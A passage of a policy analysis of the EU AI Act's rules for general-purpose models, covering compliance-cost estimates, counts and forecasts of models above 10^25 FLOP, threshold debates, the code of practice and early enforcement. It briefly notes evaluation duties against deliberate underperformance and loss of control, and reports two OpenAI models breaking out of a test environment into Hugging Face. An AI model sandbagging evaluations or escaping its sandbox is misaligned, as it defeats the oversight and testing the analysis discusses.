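The Future Society counted only evaluations, documentation and quality management, which it regarded as new work. It argued that companies already did much of the rest, for instance by training models to filter out harmful speech because customers wanted this, and by using efficient hardware because it saved money. But the low scores for copyright and energy use in Stanford's June test suggest that some of this work would have been new to many developers. The estimate has no separate line for the summary of copyrighted training data, the checks on data sources or the measurement of energy use.

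The estimate also assumes that a developer complies only once. Article 28b required appropriate safety and cybersecurity throughout a model's life, which suggests repeated testing as users find new ways to misuse it. The estimate has no separate line for security against theft or for the legal risk of publicly describing training data.

Delay could matter more than any of these. The consultants of 2021 had called late entry to the market "a major opportunity cost", but neither they nor The Future Society estimated its size. By a rough calculation, a company that expects a return of 10 per cent a year on its €234 million would lose about €2 million for each month the model sat unused, twice the whole estimated cost of compliance. There might be no delay if the new team worked alongside the developer's existing testers.

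### The rules that negotiators adopted instead

The text that The Future Society had costed was out of date within days. The final Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to have a quality management system, and it lets them carry out adversarial testing themselves. Hacker regretted that the testing could be done internally and wanted outsiders involved. Without these two items, the estimate for a 10^25 FLOP model falls to about €513,000, a little over half the original total.

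But The Future Society had not separately estimated the cost of the stricter tier's duties on incident reporting, security and systemic risk. Its figure was probably too high for the eight models between 10^24 and 10^25, which now needed little more than documentation and copyright work. For the two models above 10^25, it could be too high or too low, depending on the measures in the later code of practice.

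None of the known negotiating texts cites the estimate. In its note to ambassadors of 28 November, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU described the proposed duties as "only very limited obligations" and gave no cost figure. Negotiators may still have read the estimate, but if so, it did not persuade them to start the stricter tier at 10^24 FLOP.

The only documented use of the estimate came afterwards, on 10 December, when Hacker cited it as evidence that compliance would take only about 1 per cent of "total development costs", even for models well below GPT-4. He concluded that everyone could afford this, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha. But The Future Society had measured the cost against the purchase of a large cluster of chips and a payroll half the size of OpenAI's, so the percentage did not necessarily apply to a European start-up.

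### How far it could replace an official assessment

The estimate is a reasonably good answer to one of the questions in an impact assessment. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could easily pay €1 million per model, or several times that. This conclusion holds after the corrections above, and it weakens the claim that the direct costs of evaluation and paperwork would drive the largest developers out of Europe.

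The estimate does not show that the rules were worth having. The Future Society did not estimate how much harm they would prevent and did not compare them with a voluntary code or with a threshold based on users. Its claim that stricter duties would not hinder innovation rests only on their cost being a small share of investment, which leaves out companies that might never enter the market.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board would also have reviewed an official study. It gave the Commission's assessment of the original Act a negative opinion before approving it on the second attempt. Reviewers might have noticed that The Future Society's estimate counted documentation twice, and would probably have asked for a calculation based on rented chips and for figures on smaller developers. The Commission could also have asked companies for confidential data on their testing and security budgets.

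Even so, The Future Society produced a usable first cost estimate in 14 pages, using public sources and some interviews. The EU institutions had nearly six months between Parliament's vote on Article 28b and the final trilogue, which was enough time to do at least as much.

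## How many models and firms the stricter rules cover, 2023–2026

When negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in December 2023, outsiders knew of one model above it and suspected a second. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33. The number of companies behind these models grew much more slowly, to about a dozen.

### Four counts that are easy to confuse

A figure for how many "models" or "companies" the stricter rules cover may refer to models above 10^25 FLOP, the companies that developed them, the providers that have notified the Commission, or the companies that have signed the code of practice.

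Outsiders can estimate the first two. The number of notifications could be lower than either, because a company that keeps its model off the EU market does not have to notify it. Notifications could also cover models outsiders have never heard of, since the duty applies as soon as a provider knows a model will cross the threshold.

The Commission does not appear to have said how many notifications it has received. Article 52 of the Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The AI Office must also have its own working list, because it sent additional questions to providers of such models when it issued its first requests for information in August 2026, according to Mätzler.

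The system depends heavily on companies reporting their own models. The Commission can step in when nobody has notified it of a model with systemic risk, but only if it learns of the model (European Commission, *Article 52*). In November 2026, The Future Society and two other organisations complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

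The number of companies that have signed the code is weak evidence of how many companies or models the stricter rules cover, because a company can sign even if its model is far below the threshold, and a company above the threshold can refuse to sign and show that it complies in some other way.

### From eight models to 33

In August 2024 Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford counted eight models above the threshold, using Epoch's estimates. The models came from seven developers: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance and Inflection.

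Anthropic was missing from the earlier list, although it had already released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both on Epoch's later list. The later list also includes GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were also available by then. Part of the increase from eight to 33 therefore came from better estimates of existing models.

Epoch looks for candidates among new releases from the leading developers, models with high scores on public tests, and the most-downloaded large models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a developer has published either a model's size and amount of training data or the chips used and the length of training, Epoch calculates the compute directly. Otherwise, it usually estimates compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much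 compute the new model probably needed. Its final estimate is the median across the tests.

To check this method, Epoch applied it to models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An authority that relied on test scores would have wrongly placed this model above the threshold.

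Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for nine of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. It lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25, though it cannot confidently rule them out.

Twelve developers made the 33 models. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each. Six of the models are within 20 per cent of the threshold, including the only ones from Aramco and Huawei and both of Inflection's. If all six turned out to be below it, nine developers would remain.

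Fewer than 12 companies may be covered in the EU, since some of those on Epoch's list may not offer their models there. The list is consistent with the often repeated range of "5–15 companies". The Commission's "handful of companies" is a little low unless several of the 12 stay out of the European market. Both estimates refer to companies, so a count of 33 models doesn't contradict them.

In November 2026, Epoch's list still had no models released after about mid-2025, and reports of more recent totals are unreliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) claims that the number of models above the threshold rose from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Developers could hardly have released that many new models so quickly. More likely, somebody compared a count of developers with a count of models.

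*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) has the longest run of comparable figures. It is a forecast written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and also uses Epoch's data.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023, as known at the time | 2, one unconfirmed | 2 | Public estimates |
| End of 2023, with later data | 4 | Not given | Kumar and Manning |
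| August 2024 | 8 | 7 | Bommasani and colleagues |
| End of 2024 | 24 | Not given | Kumar and Manning |
| April 2025 | About 30 | Not given | Kumar and Manning |
| About mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 12 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026, forecast | 51 to 119, median 77 | Not given | Kumar and Manning |

### How the 2025 guidelines limit the numbers

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a marker of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. At least 324 models were probably above it in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch listed about a tenth as many above 10^25 FLOP, so most general-purpose models are outside the stricter tier.

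The number that must comply at any one time is smaller still. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports a search for the training-content summaries that every provider must publish. In August 2026 the researchers found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, not counting models that have until 2027 to comply. Only one of the summaries they found came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

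These are counts of documents, and a document may cover more than one model. Google published a single summary for a whole family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modified version of Luna, OpenAI may not need a second summary, but AIAL intends to treat such models as separate in future. Epoch counts a model and its later variants as one if they share the same main training run. Counting every variant separately would give a much larger number for the same products.

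The guidelines also cover models that generate video from text. This was still unclear in April 2025, when Kumar and Manning wondered whether the Act would apply to video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Three of the 33 models on Epoch's list are video generators, namely Sora and two versions of Google's Veo. The provider of a video model could still argue that its model is not general enough to be covered.

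For firms that adapt other companies' models, the limit is one-third of the original training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a firm adapting it becomes a provider only if it uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25. That is more than the threshold for the stricter tier itself. By the rule of thumb for training compute, adapting the model on one billion tokens of a firm's own documents takes

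6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The firm could repeat this more than 5,000 times before reaching the limit. At the $2 per chip-hour that Clark assumed, an adaptation large enough to reach it would cost nearly $9 million in computing alone, not counting failed runs. Very few businesses that customise a model for their own use will spend this much.

Without such a rule, the number of providers would have been almost impossible to predict, because anyone can download and modify an open model. But under the rule, a firm that removed an open model's safeguards would normally not become a provider, because removing them can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

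The transitional period temporarily reduces the number further. Nearly all the models on Epoch's list came out before 2 August 2025, so providers that already had them on the EU market have until August 2027 to make them comply. Most of the companies have since released newer models, so few are outside the rules altogether. But an estimate of compliance work in 2026 based on all 33 models would include many that did not yet have to comply.

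### Forecasts to 2028

In March 2024 Clark predicted, based on training costs, that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated". He estimated that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP model cost about $104 million, which very few companies had spent on a single training run. A 10^25 FLOP model cost about a tenth as much, and he thought many companies, including Mistral, had already spent that.

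He was right about the models, whose known number rose from two to 33 in about a year and a half. He was probably also right about Mistral, as Epoch later put its Mistral Large model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. His prediction holds up less well for companies. Supporters of the rules had spoken in 2023 of fewer than 20 regulated companies, and Epoch's list has 12 developers. The negotiators do not appear to have published their own expected number, which an impact assessment would normally have included, so nobody can say exactly how far off they were.

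Kumar and Manning made a more formal forecast in April 2025. They started from the total amount of computing available for AI, rather than from individual companies' plans, and worked down to the number of models in four steps:

- They assumed that computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data, with three times as much weight on the former.
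- They allotted 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
- They drew the largest model's share of all training compute from a range of 5 to 50 per cent.
- They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest one typically received about 90 per cent.

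They then drew models at random from each size range until the models had used up that range's compute. They ran the whole calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The intervals below contain the middle 90 per cent of the results.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Median | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32–64 | 45 | 3–11 | 7 |
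| 2026 | 51–119 | 77 | 12–38 | 24 |
| 2027 | 76–201 | 117 | 27–81 | 47 |
| 2028 | 103–306 | 165 | 45–148 | 81 |

These running totals include older models that companies may have withdrawn. In the median forecast, the number of new models rises each year, with 32 in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

The result depends heavily on the largest model's share of all training compute. At most two companies can train models of that size if each model uses half of the total, compared with as many as 20 if each uses 5 per cent. Historical shares ranged from 15 per cent for Google's Minerva in 2022 to 46 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020. The division of compute between training and other uses is also uncertain. Kumar and Manning start with a training share of 40 per cent in 2024, while another estimate they cite is 90 per cent.

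When they ran their method for 2020 to 2023, its ranges included every observed number. This is a fairly weak test because they had used data from the same years to build the model, though they regard it as considerable evidence for the forecast. The result for 2024 is somewhat more encouraging, with a median of 23 models against Epoch's count of 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data.

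Kumar and Manning warn against reading their estimate as a forecast of how many models the Act will cover. It could be too high because it includes models offered only outside the EU and cannot account for companies that keep a model out of Europe because of the rules. But Epoch's database of notable models also misses some that would count. Kumar and Manning thought companies that modify models might add to the total, but the one-third rule, issued three months later, leaves few of them in scope.

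In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It first estimated the size of the largest training run from how much a company would invest in chips, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. It then projected how many other models would come close to that size. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median for nearly the same date is 24. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

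Either forecast implies a lot of work for the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With 77 models above the threshold, each staff member would oversee about two. Letting related models from one company share a file would reduce the work, but the office would have more to do if it wanted to test models itself instead of reading what providers send.

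### Pressure to revise the threshold

France had asked for a review of the threshold before the Act was even adopted. A year later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a practical reason for one. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the leading American models on many tests of reasoning. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which by DeepSeek's own account uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

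6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold, and no DeepSeek model is among Epoch's 33. The Commission could still have designated R1 individually, but the case suggested the automatic test could miss a leading model while covering older and weaker ones, such as Inflection-2.

In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief governments on an update. That October its science service, the Joint Research Centre, released a collection of outside studies on classifying models. The European Commission (2025) presented the collection as scientific groundwork for applying the Act.

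One of these studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to count the people who interact directly with a model. It argues that some risks, such as bias, become serious when a model is widely used, even if it is far from the technological frontier. The Council presidency's draft of November 2023 contained a similar idea but counted business users. Adding reach as another test would bring more models into the stricter tier. The number would fall only if the Commission also raised the compute threshold or excused models with few users.

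Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly by combining scores from tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a single number. A statistical method would find the combination that best captures the differences between models. A model would count as high-impact if it scored above a threshold based on a reference model chosen by the authority.

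A threshold based on how a model's capabilities compare with those of a reference model could cover an efficient model such as R1 and leave out one that had used a lot of compute to little effect. It would not settle how many models the tier should cover, because that depends on the reference model. If the Commission chose GPT-4 and never changed it, the number would grow every year, as it has under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it kept updating the reference to the latest models, the number could stay roughly stable, but companies would find it harder to predict whether a new model would be covered.

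By spring 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported on 9 April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. He saw a tension between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable for companies.

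The simplest change would be to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the negotiators' draft of November 2023. In mid-2025 this would have removed nearly all models from the tier. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only xAI's Grok-3 and, speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below the threshold.

By the end of 2026, the same change would have a smaller and short-lived effect. The median forecast for that date is 24 models above 10^26, about the same as the number above 10^25 at the end of 2024. For the end of 2027 it is 47, compared with 45 above the lower threshold at the end of 2025. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore return the number of covered models to about its level two years earlier, and the Commission would face the same problem again about two years later.

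Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest model, covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest to date. In the median forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a steady number would make it much easier for the AI Office to plan its work. The threshold would also suit the Act's focus on the most advanced models.

The drawback of a relative threshold is that one company's training run could change every other company's duties. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of that would have covered only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates. Companies could have released the other 19 without the stricter duties because xAI had used more compute. Kumar and Manning accept that this matters if risk depends on the absolute amount of compute.

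The Commission appears not to have proposed or adopted a delegated act changing the threshold by early December 2026. National representatives on the AI Board, which advises the Commission, met on 18 November and heard a review of technological developments, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no plan to change the threshold. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in December, the new threshold would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, because Parliament and the Council have three months to object.

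## What the code of practice requires and what it costs, 2025–2026

The 10^25 threshold determines which providers face the stricter duties, but the Act gives little idea of how much work those duties involve. Evaluating a model by state-of-the-art methods, for example, could take a few weeks or require a permanent department, and anyone estimating the cost of the rules in 2023 had to guess which. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, removed much of that uncertainty by setting out specific tasks and deadlines.

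### Drafting and legal status

European standards bodies usually work out the technical detail of EU product law, but they can take years. The duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice, which was quicker. According to *From Code to Compliance* by Prović (2025), who works at the AI Office, thirteen experts led the drafting for eleven months, and more than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed over four rounds. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired one of the working groups. Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper had given 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, was a vice-chair.

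The Commission promises that providers that sign the voluntary code will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways. But following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, even for signatories.

Two of the code's three chapters apply to all providers, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each measure in them. The transparency chapter centres on a standard form for documenting a model. The provider keeps the form up to date, stores it for at least ten years and normally answers requests from downstream firms within 14 days.

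The copyright chapter has five measures, some of which require engineering as well as legal work. When providers crawl the web for training data, they must respect machine-readable opt-outs, stay out of paywalled content and skip sites that authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They must also build safeguards against output that infringes copyright and set up a contact point for complaints.

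The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. It has 40 pages and ten commitments, and is likely to account for most of the code's cost.

### The safety framework and evaluations

Each signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how the company will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and the safeguards that each tier would call for. The framework must also estimate when the company will reach the next tier. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release, and review it at least once a year.

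Four risks are compulsory in every assessment:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk and reassessed the model.

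The code sets demanding standards for evaluations. Testers must try to draw out the model's full capabilities, with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power and time. The code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

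Outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this step if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. After release, it must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

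This brought back an expense that seemed to have gone in December 2023, when the final Act let providers do their own adversarial testing. The code also brought back part of the quality management system that Parliament had wanted. A company can meet its governance duties under the code by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and making the executives who run research or products responsible for managing it. Another executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors that work, and an internal audit function helps to check it.

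The salaries and fees that The Future Society assumed in 2023 give a rough estimate of what the evaluations cost. It estimated that an internal team of five working for four months on a 10^25 model would cost €483,000. Five people spending 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks would do about the same amount of labour, so the cost would be similar. For outside testing, it assumed ten days of experts' time and a cost of €92,000 per round. Doubling the time to 20 days raises that to about €120,000, or €480,000 for all four risks.

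A full assessment would then cost a little under €1 million per model. This estimate excludes computing and any repairs, and a regulator might expect much larger teams. The cost may also rise without any change to the code, because evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. When one company develops a better test, the others may have to adopt it.

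### Security, model reports and incidents

The security commitment protects a model's weights until the company publishes or deletes them. At a minimum, the company must plan for disloyal insiders and for an outside group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals. The code assumes that such a group would spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The required measures include:

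- a register of every device that holds the weights;
- strong encryption;
- background checks on staff with access;
- regular simulated attacks;
- a team that responds to alerts.

A company can replace most of these with alternatives that achieve the same objective.

Security is probably the hardest part of the chapter to price. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of euros on a model has good reason to guard it anyway, so it would spend much of its security budget even without the rules. But a company with weak security might have to rebuild its computer systems. A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, so the burden shrinks as open models improve.

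Before release, the company also writes a model report for the AI Office. In it, the company must justify the decision to proceed, describe the evaluations and all relevant results, include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can release the model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later, which makes paperwork less likely to delay the release.

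Serious incidents have deadlines of their own. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

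The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Even if few incidents occur in a year, the company needs people on call and records already in place to meet a two-day deadline.

### Lighter terms for small firms and weaker models

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may write less detailed model reports if they lack the capacity for more. They can assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and the AI Office may help them arrange outside evaluations. They still have to evaluate and secure their models, so these concessions reduce administrative work more than technical work.

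Companies of any size can use a more valuable concession. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant tests and the company knows of no other reason to expect more risk. The company can then skip outside evaluation and, in most cases, the six-monthly updates and the public summary. A model already on the market when the code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A company that releases one frontier model and several cheaper ones could therefore reserve the most expensive work for the frontier model.

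In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to keep the group small. Otherwise, a provider that used just over 10^25 operations to train a model would have to follow a text written for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

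### Who signed

In April 2026, the European Commission's public web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed all three chapters. By September the Commission had removed eight little-known organisations and added one company, leaving 21, without giving a reason on the page. The large signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, remained, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that had fought binding rules in 2023.

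Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the duties on transparency and copyright. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Meta refused to sign and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta faces the same legal duties as the other companies.

Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, four have signed the whole code and xAI has signed the safety chapter. These five made 23 of the 33 models. The other seven are Meta, Nvidia, Inflection, Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. Some of these seven may not offer such models in the EU.

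The signatures are some evidence about cost. Five leading developers judged the safety chapter bearable, or at least preferable to proving compliance without it. xAI accepted that chapter, probably the most expensive of the three, and rejected the other two, which suggests that cost was not the only objection to the code.

### Published cost estimates

No EU institution appears to have published an estimate of what the code costs a provider. The drafters wrote only that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merit significant investment of time and resources". The Commission has promised that signing the code will involve less administrative work than complying in other ways, but it has given no figure.

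The only estimate for the code itself seems to be an informal one by Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI until 2024. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he judged that a large company already managing major risks would need to add at most one programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. He allowed that it might be more, but "certainly not several dozen". At the salaries that The Future Society assumed for such staff, three people would cost about €825,000 a year.

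*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article on the code, cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance for a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that. High-risk systems have to meet a different set of requirements, so these figures don't measure the cost of following the code.

The paper *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two older cost estimates for the Act, €400,000 and 17 per cent of development costs. The first matches the figure the Center for Data Innovation published for quality systems in 2021, before any rules for general-purpose models existed. The paper also mentions fines of up to 7 per cent of revenue, but the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent.

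| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Produced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.82–1.41 million per model | Parliament's 2023 text, for models of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | Calculation from salaries, fees and older studies | The Future Society, which favoured stricter rules |
| Up to three extra staff | Second draft of the code, for a large company already managing risks | Personal judgement | Brundage, on his own newsletter |
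| About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | One high-risk system | Official estimate of 2024 | German Federal Statistical Office |
| Up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs | AI systems and models under the Act in general | Repeats earlier publications | *Red Teaming AI Policy* |

The first two estimates are similar, but they could both be wrong in the same direction. Neither includes the cost of a major improvement in security or of delay.

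### How much of the work is new

Brundage's figure is low because he counted only incremental cost. He noted that most of the relevant companies had already promised to assess and reduce major risks, and that many published "system cards" covering much of the same material.

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by searching the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety and security measures in the code's third draft, of March 2025. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies.

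This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the measures, but weaker evidence that the measures cost little. If five of more than a dozen companies have a documented precedent for a measure, most of the group may still have none. A relevant passage may also be less strict than the code, and a company may not do everything it has written down. Stelling and colleagues warned against treating their work as an indication of legal compliance.

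The code differs from a company's own policy mostly in its level of detail. Prović observes that the code has templates, timelines and formal structures where the voluntary commitments left companies free to choose. She makes an exception for the copyright measures, which come from existing EU law rather than international practice. A company that already had a safety policy might therefore find the copyright chapter a bigger change than its length suggests.

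Laws elsewhere reduce the incremental cost further. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a free example safety framework that draws on both the code and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. A company that has to write such a document for California anyway can reuse much of it for the EU. An official assessment would have had to decide how much of the shared cost to attribute to the EU, which is partly a matter of convention.

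Brundage thought even large companies could not reasonably meet one requirement in the second draft. For the highest risk tiers, the target for engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's abilities during evaluations was 75 per cent of the hours a company spent on its largest project unrelated to safety. That project might be the next frontier model, with hundreds of people working on it, so a company would have had to nearly double its engineering staff or cut back its main work.

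The final code has no such target and requires only "adequate" staffing. The line in the draft that set the target could have raised the cost from a few salaries to hundreds, and independent experts removed it after public feedback. The consultation partly served the purpose of an impact assessment, at least by catching requirements that were plainly disproportionate.

Brundage also warned that a rule can be affordable and still do harm. If safety staff have to rewrite existing documents in a slightly different form, they have less time for the safety work those documents describe. He also worried that forecasts of future capabilities sent to the AI Office could show hackers whom to attack and what to look for. The final code reduces the rewriting by letting companies refer to reports they have already submitted, but it still requires the forecasts.

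### The complaints of 2025

That summer, industry objected more to timing and uncertainty than to any particular cost. In July 2025, 44 chief executives of large European companies asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to postpone the rules for general-purpose models by two years. Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said companies needed enough time to implement the rules, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

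They had a strong case on timing. The final code came out 23 calendar days before the duties began to apply, less time than the 20 business days suggested for a single evaluation. The year without enforcement and the longer deadline for models already on the market eased the time pressure considerably. Brundage had complained about the "insane schedule" months earlier, and blamed Parliament for not asking for the drafting to start sooner.

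*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) gives the fullest account of what companies found difficult. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study with support from the German AI Association. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, held in September and October 2025. Companies supported the Act's aims but complained of redundant documentation, high compliance costs and a disproportionate burden on small firms. Some also expected longer development times and sceptical investors.

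These complaints deserve some weight because they came from people trying to apply the law, and because the study also included civil society groups that defended it. But the interviews covered the whole Act, including its high-risk rules, and the participants ranged from banks to healthcare companies. The study groups their answers by theme and doesn't estimate costs, so it can't show whether a frontier model developer spends €1 million or €20 million a year complying with the code.

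### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had been dealing with the AI Office for a year before it gained formal powers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It may use its formal powers where such talks are not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found the AI Office very cooperative during that first year.

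The tone changed with the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler found that the "simple request" demanded more than its title suggests, and that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology blog, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. That exceeds the number of signatories, so some of the recipients must not have signed the code.

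According to the same article, one set of questions covered the safety of the most advanced models, and another covered copyright and transparency. The second set was aimed especially at companies that had not joined the voluntary talks or published training summaries. If this is right, cooperating early probably saved companies some work later. But the companies that stayed away may also have been the least prepared, and if so they would have faced more questions anyway.

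That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development, and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Benifei's complaint doesn't establish whether OpenAI missed that deadline, since the company could have reported to the AI Office confidentially. But it suggests that a duty to report may have little effect until someone checks compliance.

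On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model under these rules by early December.

The visible burden of enforcement has so far been meetings, documents and answers to questions. No provider appears to have published the hours or money it spent on them. The threat of penalties may affect budgets more. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, which could justify spending well beyond what the code requires.

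### A break-even illustration

Even without an official estimate, one can ask how much good the rules would have to do to justify their cost. To illustrate the method with assumed figures, suppose that 15 companies each spend an extra €5 million a year because of the stricter rules, and that the harm the rules might prevent is a single disaster costing €10 billion.

15 × €5 million = €75 million a year

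€75 million ÷ €10 billion = 0.0075

The rules' benefits equal their costs if they reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.75 percentage points, for example from 2 per cent to 1.25 per cent. That means preventing one such disaster about every 133 years on average.

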